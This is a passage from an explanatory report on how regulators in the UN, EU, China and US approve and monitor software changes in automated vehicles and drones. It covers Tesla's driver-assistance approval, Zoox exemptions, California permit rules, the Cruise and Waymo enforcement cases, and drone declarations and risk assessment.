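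The manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the first answer. As a safeguard, Regulation 156 requires the authority to review the manufacturer's decisions periodically, particularly decisions not to notify it of an update, and allows it to check only a sample. The records make this review possible, and a company that habitually gave the first answer for convenience would risk losing its certificate. But customers may have been driving with the camera update for a year or more before an official reviews it.

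### Extensions, and cars already on the road

Under UN vehicle regulations, a modification generally follows the same procedure as a change to a car's update arrangements under Regulation 156. The manufacturer notifies the authority, which either accepts that the existing approval still covers the vehicle or asks for a further test report. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and tells the other countries that apply the regulation. A large enough change needs a new approval.

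Changing a vehicle's type approval does not necessarily allow the manufacturer to update cars that people already own. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) distinguished type-approval law, under which an authority grants the extension or new approval, from registration law, which has to allow the manufacturer to install the update on registered vehicles. Zastrow wanted countries to harmonise their laws so that manufacturers could install updates on registered vehicles everywhere.

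On 4 June 2026, a revised version of Regulation 156 became binding on the countries that apply it, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the revision as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, except for systems it does not plan to update.

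Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a car may drive in a country whose officials never assessed it. It is still unsettled whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the manufacturer's register, a question from Japan recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Without that access, an official abroad could read the car's software identification number but could not look up the software it refers to.

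Many of the regulations for individual functions also need new wording before the numbers can work as intended. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to amend thirteen of them, including those on steering, automated lane-keeping and driver assistance. The plan would also let a manufacturer get separate approvals for the software on registered cars and on new ones, which may have different hardware. A later draft dropped a requirement that cars approved under the lane-keeping and driver-assistance regulations meet the revised Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that at a meeting in February 2026, a representative of OICA, the manufacturers' international association, doubted that adding RXSWIN rules to every regulation would achieve much. Participants were also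 told that the work had no specific deadline.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Steering is relatively easy to regulate in this way because an authority can set numerical requirements for it. It can set fewer for a system that does all the driving. The UN's vehicle forum voted for a regulation on such systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will be Regulation 185, according to the final edits recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. If objections don't block it before the objection period ends in January 2027, each country must still write it into its own law. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal completes that step, as the European Commission (2025) explained in a proposal on earlier UN rules.

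The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries without type approval can use as a basis for their own rules. In the United States, for example, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what this parallel text demands of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks;
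- tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads;
- a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task;
- monitoring and reporting after deployment.

According to UN News (2026), the safety management system must cover the driving system's full life cycle and be audited, and simulations and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Reports after deployment will include "reportable occurrences", particular kinds of event that the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs helps to explain.

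Because Regulation 185 is a type-approval regulation, the manufacturer takes a change to an approved driving system back to the authority for confirmation, an extension or a new approval. Deciding which changes need to go back will be harder than it is for steering. For example, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that a car can detect a child at a crossing in time to stop, and support the claim with 10,000 simulated crossings and a week of track tests. If it then retrains the vision software, the claim may still be true, but all the evidence for it comes from software that the car no longer runs.

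An authority that took the strict view would want to see almost every retrained model. One that relied on the audited safety management system would let the manufacturer repeat the tests, amend the safety case and carry on, using in-service reports to catch any problems that were missed. The second approach is more practical for companies that retrain often, but it depends heavily on the first audit and on the authority reading the reports. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of a framework that will need refining, not as proof that the technology works.

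### The EU's own rules, and a limit on numbers

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, dated 5 August 2022, sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles (European Commission, 2022). It covers shuttles and delivery vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. These uses do not include a car that could drive itself anywhere.

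An approval under the regulation covers the vehicle and its driving system. Member states still decide where these vehicles may operate and who may run a transport service with them, so a company can hold a valid EU approval and still have nowhere to operate its vehicles.

When the regulation took effect, manufacturers could get approval only for small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 vehicles per type per year. In 2025 the Commission announced plans to first lift this limit for automated parking and then widen the permitted uses. It is unclear how far these changes had progressed by December 2026.

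A production cap is a crude safety measure, but it suits software fairly well because it limits how many cars a faulty update can reach, regardless of who failed to spot the fault. The cap applies to each year's production, so this protection weakens over time. After five years of maximum production, one update could reach 7,500 cars.

### China's catalogue with limits attached

In China, a manufacturer cannot sell a new vehicle model until the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has added it to a national catalogue. The catalogue is an approved list, but in December 2025 the ministry used it for something closer to individual authorisation when it admitted the first two models with conditional automation. These cars drive themselves within set limits, and a person must take over when prompted.

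Each entry came with its own limits. A Changan model could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on particular expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on particular expressways in Beijing. Designated fleet companies would operate the cars, so private buyers could not use the feature. The 2018 British list did not provide for such limits.

China also restricts how a manufacturer can change a car after the ministry has listed it. Under a policy the ministry issued in 2021, a manufacturer needs approval to add or update an automated-driving function over the air. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to file updates with the ministry, with stricter requirements for updates that have a greater effect. A manufacturer can go ahead with a minor update after filing it, but must supply test evidence if an update changes the car's listed technical parameters and get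 approval if it involves automated driving.

These rules would cover the retrained camera software more reliably than Regulation 156 if the software were part of an automated-driving function, because they require approval for any update to such a function, whatever the manufacturer thinks of the old test results. The manufacturer still decides which of the three groups an update falls into, and much again depends on that decision if the software is part of a driver-assistance feature, which leaves the driver responsible.

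### Article 39 and Tesla's driver-assistance system

Type approval depends on having a regulation to test against, which is a problem for new technology. Article 39 of the EU's 2018 vehicle-approval law lets one member state provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not accommodate, if it finds the technology at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is valid only in that state at first. Other states can recognise it, and the European Commission can extend it to the whole EU if enough member states vote in favour. Ford used Article 39 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

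On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the Tesla system then named Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets, but the driver remains responsible throughout and has to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel at once. RDW said when it announced the approval that the system is not self-driving.

Reports differ slightly on the legal basis. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) describes an approval under UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, with more than 400 requirements. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* explains that the Commission is examining whether the system is equally safe because it does not fully comply with Regulation 171. The accounts are compatible if RDW applied the regulation where it could and Article 39 to the rest.

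In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data on European driving, and its own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. The main comparison was with recent Teslas without the system. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which makes the approval look more like an individual authorisation with a condition.

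Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), RDW says commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish, and Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. RDW has also become more cautious in describing the result. When it announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but it later described the system as "at least as safe".

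American experience is hard to apply to European cars because the software is different. Popa reports that a US congressman has asked the federal safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed dozens of drivers asleep. RDW says that the European and American versions are not comparable. That is a fair point about the approval, which covers only the European software, but it also makes an American safety record, good or bad, weak evidence about European cars.

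In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected to a procedure in which a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across Europe on the basis of one country's decision. Not all national authorities have deferred to the Dutch. Finland's Traficom (2026) has been doing its own assessment of the system, particularly in Finnish conditions. By early December about a dozen states, most of them small, had recognised the approval.

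ETSC also objected that the system allowed drivers to set a speed up to 50% above the limit, and in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) it called on governments to reject that function and one other. France and Germany also pressed for changes. Tesla cut the margin to 10%, and Jakobi reports that it now resets to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and get earlier warnings if their attention wanders. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and a letter from the Commission indicated that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

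As a result, member states will vote on a system that differs from the one RDW approved in April. The known changes make it stricter, so most of the Dutch evidence probably still applies. The new warnings are harder to judge because their effect depends on how drivers react to them, which tests of the old warnings cannot establish.

The vote is due on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France's transport minister said on 4 December that France will vote in favour and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. Tesla would then presumably have to disable the system in cars whose owners already use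 it, including nearly 40,000 in the Netherlands.

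## Driverless-car permits and exemptions in the United States

A company can put a driverless car on American roads without federal approval of its driving software. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate a vehicle or order a recall, but it does not approve vehicles before sale. A regulator examines a company's driverless cars in advance only if the company needs an exemption from the standards or a state permit.

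### Self-certification and its limits

A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle that fails any applicable standard, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). No standard yet measures how well a car drives itself. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a July 2026 announcement, describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first such standards. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments. According to the law firm Covington (2026), these are voluntary, the agency neither approves nor comments on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

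Whether a company needs federal permission therefore depends on the car's equipment. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses cars with conventional controls, and Quartz (2026) reports that it has not needed an exemption. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, needs one because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and can travel in either direction. Zoox would not have needed NHTSA's permission to deploy the same software in an ordinary car.

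Under self-certification, the manufacturer also interprets the standards first. Zoox certified its robotaxi as compliant, and NHTSA began investigating the certification in 2022. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025, when it granted Zoox a limited exemption, according to Gullapalli (2025), in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox’s self-driving vehicles*. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) still defended the certification while acknowledging that NHTSA read the standards differently. As a condition of the exemption, the US Department of Transportation required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied. The exemption allowed only demonstrations and covered individually identified vehicles, which Zoox could not sell or use to carry paying passengers.

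### Exemptions under Part 555

To charge fares, Zoox needed another kind of exemption, under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. An applicant must show that it meets one of four grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the vehicle safety law. Zoox relied on the ground that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied with them. The law limits exemptions on this ground to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and to two years at a time.

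Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards. One of them requires a brake pedal, which a car with no human driver does not need. Others cover windscreen wipers, rear visibility, glass and crash protection. The application described the driving system and how Zoox would run its service. NHTSA asked further questions about both, then published redacted versions of the papers and took public comments for 30 days. Although the exemption concerned equipment, NHTSA also considered the software under the test of overall safety, because a car without a brake pedal relies on software to brake safely.

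NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Under an "enhanced oversight" condition, the agency will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures. While considering the application, the agency had said that it might change operating terms through published letters and that some terms could last for a vehicle's useful life. Carscoops (2026), citing Reuters, writes that Zoox must provide extra reports, use only US-based remote operators and publish a map of where its vehicles run. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds a serious safety issue.

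This arrangement should let NHTSA start Zoox with limited operations and expand them without another application that takes almost a year. The wording of each authorisation will determine whether Zoox needs permission for an update that changes only how well the car drives. The production cap also limits the number of cars a bad update can reach to 5,000 over the two years, much as the EU's small-series limit does.

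NHTSA is trying to make exemptions easier to get. In July 2026 it announced a rule that lets it exempt vehicles built before the exemption takes effect, and said it was reviewing an application from Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board. It is also rewriting the equipment standards, and says companies may no longer need individual exemptions once that is done. NHTSA would then lose the chance to attach terms like Zoox's to cars without pedals. Standards for driving performance could fill that gap, but work on them has only just begun.

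### California's three permits

A federal exemption does not replace state permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can deploy driverless cars commercially. The DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Most companies must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing stage, and developers of heavy trucks must drive 500,000.

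Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes California as the only state that requires a set number of test miles. It cites research suggesting that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. California requires a driverless taxi company to complete 100,000 miles, which can reveal common faults but provide little evidence about rare, serious crashes.

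The rules require companies to describe their safety case at every stage. It must cover component failures, unsafe behaviour when nothing has failed, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and the company's operations. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review it.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company testing with a driver to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages and to have a training programme for its test drivers. The company must already have tested the cars in controlled conditions that resemble each operating domain it plans to use, but the safety case does not have to describe the domain until the next stage. The application must list every test vehicle and the version of its driving software. The permit lasts two years, and the company cannot charge passengers. It must apply to modify the permit for changes such as adding vehicles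 or drivers or changing its driver training. The rule's list of examples does not include a new software version, but the list is not exhaustive.

Before testing without a driver, the company must complete its first 50,000 miles throughout the intended operating domain. It must give the DMV an assessment of the data from those miles, and its safety case must now describe the domain and the work of any remote staff. It must keep its permit for testing with a driver, and it still cannot charge fares. To change specified operating terms later, such as the days the cars run, it needs at least 25,000 more test miles and the DMV's approval, and that approval restarts the permit's two-year term.

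Deployment requires a second 50,000 miles of testing, this time without a driver. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must also submit a year's data on hard braking, collisions and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue by itself. It must define the operating domain and certify that the cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The application must either identify any conditions the cars cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, or explain how the cars will safely stop driving themselves when they encounter them.

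The DMV grants the permit only if it is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, death or injury. As Covington points out, the rules do not define that phrase, so the DMV has considerable discretion. A deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

### Which changes need a new decision

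The holder of a deployment permit needs the DMV's approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- moving to a different level of automation, or adding one;
- using a new type of road;
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph;
- entering a new geographic area;
- removing a restricted condition, such as a bar on driving in fog;
- adding a make or model of vehicle;
- changing the days or hours of operation.

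For each of these, the company must submit an updated safety case and, for most vehicles, complete at least 25,000 more test miles. Other updates are not on the list, even if they replace the software that recognises pedestrians. If the delivery robot from the earlier example came under these rules, its maker would need approval for night running but not for the retrained vision software.

The rules require an applicant to certify that it will make updates available at least once a year, or whenever safety requires. It must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the updates that the manufacturer has tested and released. If a company had to wait for approval of every update, it might have to stop customers' cars from driving themselves in the meantime.

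The DMV still has some control over undisclosed changes. It can suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys cars with autonomous functions that it left out of its application. After an incident, it can demand the version number of the software involved. It can also suspend a permit if a company fails to report changed application information within ten business days, but the section this rule refers to applies that deadline only to changes to the company's name, contact details and remote staff, not to a safety case that an update has made obsolete.

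### Reports, and the second California regulator

Companies with deployment permits must send the DMV copies of their federal crash reports and report the miles their cars have driven each quarter. Companies with driverless cars also report immobilizations every quarter, while companies whose cars need a person ready to take over report system failures. If a company files a safety defect report with NHTSA, it must give the DMV a copy the same day. The reports required during testing depend on the type of permit and whether the car has a driver.

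The California DMV replaced "disengagement" reports, which recorded when a test car's driving system switched off, with system-failure reports. Companies had argued that many disengagements were routine and unrelated to safety. The new reports should contain fewer harmless events, but they rely more on the company's judgement about what counts as a failure.

The DMV also gets some information from outside the company. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, so the DMV still relies on the company to forward it. In other cases, the officer sends a copy directly to the DMV.

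California's DMV decides whether driverless cars can use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that use them to carry passengers, and Covington says the new DMV rules don't change the commission's requirements. After receiving its federal exemption, Zoox was still working with regulators in California and Nevada to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. A paid Zoox ride in San Francisco therefore requires permission from one federal agency and two state ones, while a Waymo ride requires only the state permissions.

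### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits with immediate effect, but let the company continue testing with safety drivers.

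The DMV alleged that when Cruise met officials the day after the crash, it showed them video only up to the first stop and did not disclose that the car had then moved. Officials said they learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that its staff had tried to show the whole video, but that connection problems had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. They also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash.

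The DMV relied on Cruise for its first account of what the car had done, and an omission is hard to spot in an account that otherwise makes sense. The DMV might have taken much longer to discover the dragging if the other agency had not known about it. But the permit system let the DMV act quickly, because it could suspend Cruise for misrepresenting safety information as well as for running unsafe cars, and did not have to find the software fault first. The current rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresentation. They also let the DMV suspend a permit, on 30 days' notice, for misleading data reports or misleading answers to its questions.

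### Waymo's freeway restriction in 2026

Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. Its own analysis finds that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

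On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways by restricting both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard". Under the 2026 rules, this means a severe injury is substantially likely if the operations continue while officials investigate. The finding lets the DMV skip the usual 30 days' notice. Waymo can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

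An order to avoid construction zones, where the cars had problems, would work only if the cars could recognise those zones, which was in doubt. The broader freeway ban did not depend on that ability, because a car can tell from its map whether it is on a freeway.

Waymo's driverless cars could still use city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported on 18 November. Waymo said it would also continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

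The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. It was apparently still in place in early December.

### A permit restriction compared with a recall

Waymo had already issued a recall for a similar problem. After its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to stop them from entering such zones on highways. In a recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and must provide a free remedy for affected vehicles nationwide. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is often a software update that the company installs itself.

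A restriction is generally likely to be faster than a recall, because the DMV only has to find that the operations are dangerous, while a recall depends on someone identifying a defect and eventually a remedy. The November restriction came six days after the cars entered the closure, whereas press coverage of the recall appeared a month after the May incidents. This comparison exaggerates the difference in protection, because KQED reports that restrictions also followed the May incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, November was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state.

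The two measures also reach different cars. The DMV's order covers every driverless Waymo car on a California freeway, whichever software version it runs, but does not apply in Arizona. A recall applies in both states, but only to cars with the defect, so others can keep driving. If the manufacturer misdiagnoses the problem, a recall can leave the danger in place. The November incidents suggest that the June remedy was incomplete, although they may have had a different cause.

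To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to send the DMV data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV will therefore judge whether a software fix works before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways, although the same update would not normally need a permit amendment. A recall does not require Waymo to convince NHTSA that a fix works before it returns a repaired car to service.

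The two systems can also work together. If a recall concerns the driving system and the company has not yet fixed the affected cars, the DMV can suspend those cars immediately. Waymo issued two more safety recalls in November, and one still had no remedy at the end of the month, according to the Carscoops report *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Congress may limit California's powers. Sidley reported in May 2026 that a pending bill, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting the introduction of a driving system if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. It is unclear how far the bill would also stop states from restricting cars already in service. If it did, regulators would have to rely more on recalls and other federal powers when a car proved dangerous on one kind of road.

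## Drones: approval of the aircraft and permission for the flight

Drone regulators usually approve the aircraft, often through a published list, and separately decide what an operator may do with it. A California deployment permit for self-driving cars, by contrast, covers the car, the company and the roads in one decision. Separating the two decisions lets thousands of operators rely on the same evidence about a drone, and lets officials concentrate on riskier flights. The approach is weak when an update changes what a drone can do without affecting anything regulators measure when they approve the aircraft.

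### Remote identification

Since September 2023, most drones in US airspace have had to broadcast their identity and position. If the transmitter is built in, the manufacturer usually has to file a declaration of compliance with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's standard for these drones covers the broadcast rather than how well the drone flies. The drone must broadcast at least once a second, report its position to within 100 feet with 95% probability, and be unable to take off if the broadcast equipment is not working.

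The manufacturer first chooses a means of compliance, a set of tests and procedures that the FAA has accepted as a way to meet the standard. According to the FAA's *Declaration of Compliance Process for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2020), the declaration then lists the make and model, the serial numbers, the identifier of the radio equipment and the means of compliance. The manufacturer must keep its test results but does not have to attach them unless the FAA asks for more information. It must also arrange regular independent audits and give the FAA the results on request.

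The sample form has no space for a software version. A manufacturer files an amended declaration to add serial numbers, correct a mistake or explain how it has resolved a safety issue. The guide mentions software updates only as something manufacturers might offer customers to keep their drones compliant. Under these rules, a manufacturer would not have to report an update that let the drone navigate a forest on its own, though it would have to tell the FAA and the public within 15 days of finding out that an update had stopped the broadcast from working properly.

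When the FAA suspects that a listed drone does not comply, it normally writes to the manufacturer and sets a deadline for a reply. The manufacturer must arrange an audit and, if the audit finds a fault, should propose a remedy. Owners can keep flying in the meantime unless the FAA immediately rescinds its acceptance of the drone's declaration of compliance. After a rescission, they can fly only at designated sites unless they make the drone compliant, for instance by adding a separate broadcast module. Under eCFR's *Rescission*, the FAA can also withdraw its acceptance of a means of compliance, which gives it grounds to rescind its acceptance of every declaration that relies on that method.

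The FAA's initial check can miss basic errors. The agency accepted a declaration of compliance for the DJI Mavic Pro Platinum, and learned of the problem only because DJI reported four weeks later that the drones did not comply. The Federal Register's *Notice of Rescission of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Remote Identification Declaration of Compliance* (2023) adds that the DJI employee named on the form no longer handled such declarations and denied filing it. The FAA rescinded the declaration almost five months after DJI's report.

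### Flight over people

A second set of declarations covers drones that fly over people. eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* divides these flights into four categories:

- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. They need no declaration.
- Category 2 drones must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy on impact.
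- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds, but they cannot fly over open-air gatherings. Elsewhere, they can fly over people only at restricted sites where everyone knows about the flight, or if they do not stay above anyone who is unprotected and uninvolved.
- Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate, as many larger aircraft do.

The limits are low for all but very light drones. Eleven foot-pounds is about 15 joules, the energy a 1 kg object gains by falling 1.5 metres. The same object reaches the Category 3 limit after falling 3.5 metres. A drone that heavy can qualify only if something such as a parachute slows its fall, or if it bends or breaks in a way that transfers much less energy to the person it hits.

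The manufacturer must show this by test, analysis or inspection, using a method that the FAA has accepted. Some commenters in the consultation asked for standard procedures, possibly with crash-test dummies, to keep manufacturers from relying on careless testing. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) says that standard tests could work well but leaves industry to develop them, because drones vary so much. Some methods destroy several drones, so the agency also allows people who build their own to propose other methods.

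The FAA publishes the accepted declarations in a database, which it calls the primary source for checking whether a drone is eligible. The drone also carries a label showing its category. Before each flight, the pilot must check the label and know which operations the drone is eligible for. The manufacturer's instructions must describe modifications that leave the drone eligible, and the pilot must ensure that any modification follows those instructions. The FAA's *Remote Pilot Operating Instructions*, written while the rule was a proposal, would have required a new declaration from anyone whose modification could affect eligibility.

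This arrangement covers software updates that change how hard a drone can hit somebody. An update that raises the top speed could push the drone past its injury limit, so the original tests would no longer support the declaration. A manufacturer can also declare a drone eligible only in some modes, provided the pilot cannot switch modes by accident. But if an update lets the drone choose its own route through a crowded square, the declaration would remain valid, because the update does not change how hard the drone can hit somebody.

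A product can also stay on a published list after its maker stops supporting it. The FAA's *Notice of Rescission of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations Over People Declaration* (2025) concerns a DJI Mavic 3 Multispectral fitted with a parachute made by AVSS. The FAA accepted AVSS's declaration in August 2024. In April 2025 AVSS asked the agency to rescind it, saying it no longer supported the combination and that the parachute was not compatible with the drone. The rescission took effect that October. The FAA also removed a combination of an AVSS parachute and a Skydio drone that had been listed for a year without a sale. Neither entry seems to have endangered anyone, but a buyer could not have learned from the list that one parachute was incompatible with its drone or that the other product had no customers.

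### Waivers and exemptions

An operator can apply for a waiver to do something that the ordinary drone rules forbid, such as flying beyond the pilot's sight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) lists the rules that the FAA can waive. The applicant describes the flights, crew, aircraft and precautions, and must show that it can operate safely under the waiver's terms. The FAA can attach conditions, such as a maximum height, a defined area or trained observers who watch for other aircraft.

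Applicants cannot automatically rely on evidence about an aircraft that another applicant has submitted. The News Media Coalition asked the FAA not to require new performance tests when an operator uses a drone model that has already received a waiver. The FAA replied that it decides waivers case by case and that renewals and changes depend on the details of the proposed operation. Each operator may therefore have to pay to prove facts about a drone that the FAA has already accepted from another operator. But a drone with a good record over farmland may be a poor choice for a city, and the FAA's approach requires officials to consider the difference.

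Waivers can show a regulator which requests are common enough to justify a general rule. According to Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's website, the FAA granted more waivers for flight over people as parachutes, standards and applications improved, then wrote the four categories so that it would not have to keep processing the paperwork.

Waivers under the small-drone rules cannot authorise a company to deliver other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. Delivery companies have generally needed an air carrier certificate and exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. The FAA also grants exemptions for heavy crop-spraying drones, and some of them let the holder use any model on a list the agency keeps in a public docket. An operator with this kind of exemption gets an individual decision with conditions, but can switch to another listed drone without asking the FAA again.

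### Class marks and standard scenarios in the EU

The EU makes the same division more systematically. Regulation 2019/945 sets requirements for the drones themselves, and Regulation 2019/947 sorts flights into three categories: open, specific and certified. Open flights need no advance permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, normally stay within 120 metres of the ground and remain in the pilot's sight. Specific flights need a declaration or an authorisation, and the rules for certified flights resemble those for ordinary aviation.

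In the open category, a class mark from C0 to C4 determines how close to people a drone can fly. A C0 drone, which weighs less than 250 grams, can fly over people not involved in the flight, but not over crowds. A C2 drone can weigh up to 4 kg but must normally stay 30 metres from uninvolved people, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. The manufacturer puts the mark on the drone after assessing it against the requirements for its class. For some classes, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it follows recognised European standards, while others need an independent testing body.

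The product regulation expressly requires manufacturers to account for software changes so that later drones still conform. If a testing body has examined the design, the manufacturer must tell it about any modification that may affect conformity. These rules are closer to vehicle type approval than to the American declaration form, although the manufacturer still decides which changes might affect conformity.

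Classes C5 and C6 are for two standard scenarios in the specific category. The first allows flights within the pilot's sight over a controlled area of ground, even in a town. The second allows flights up to 2 km from the pilot in sparsely populated places, with observers watching the airspace. The operator declares to the national authority that it meets the published conditions, and can begin once the authority confirms that it has received a complete declaration. No official assesses each flight, so the scenario's conditions have to be strict enough for everyone who uses it.

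### A risk assessment from start to finish

Other operations in the specific category generally need an operational authorisation. Operators usually prepare their application using the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The following example uses version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024.

Suppose a company wants to fly spare parts across a suburb. Its drone weighs 10 kg, has a 2-metre wingspan and flies at up to 30 metres per second. It will fly beyond the pilot's sight, 100 metres up in uncontrolled airspace, over areas with up to 4,000 residents per square kilometre.

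The company first scores the ground risk, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people underneath. A drone up to 3 metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second, flying over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, scores 6. Each tenfold increase in population density adds one point. The company can subtract points for precautions, including one for a parachute with good supporting evidence and one for a basic argument that most people in the suburb will be indoors or otherwise under cover. With both, the final ground score is 4.

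The company then finds the air risk, on a scale from *a*, where a drone should almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*. Low-level flight in uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area starts at *c*. The two results together give the assurance level, from I to VI:

| Final ground score | Air risk *a* | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* | Air risk *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
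| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

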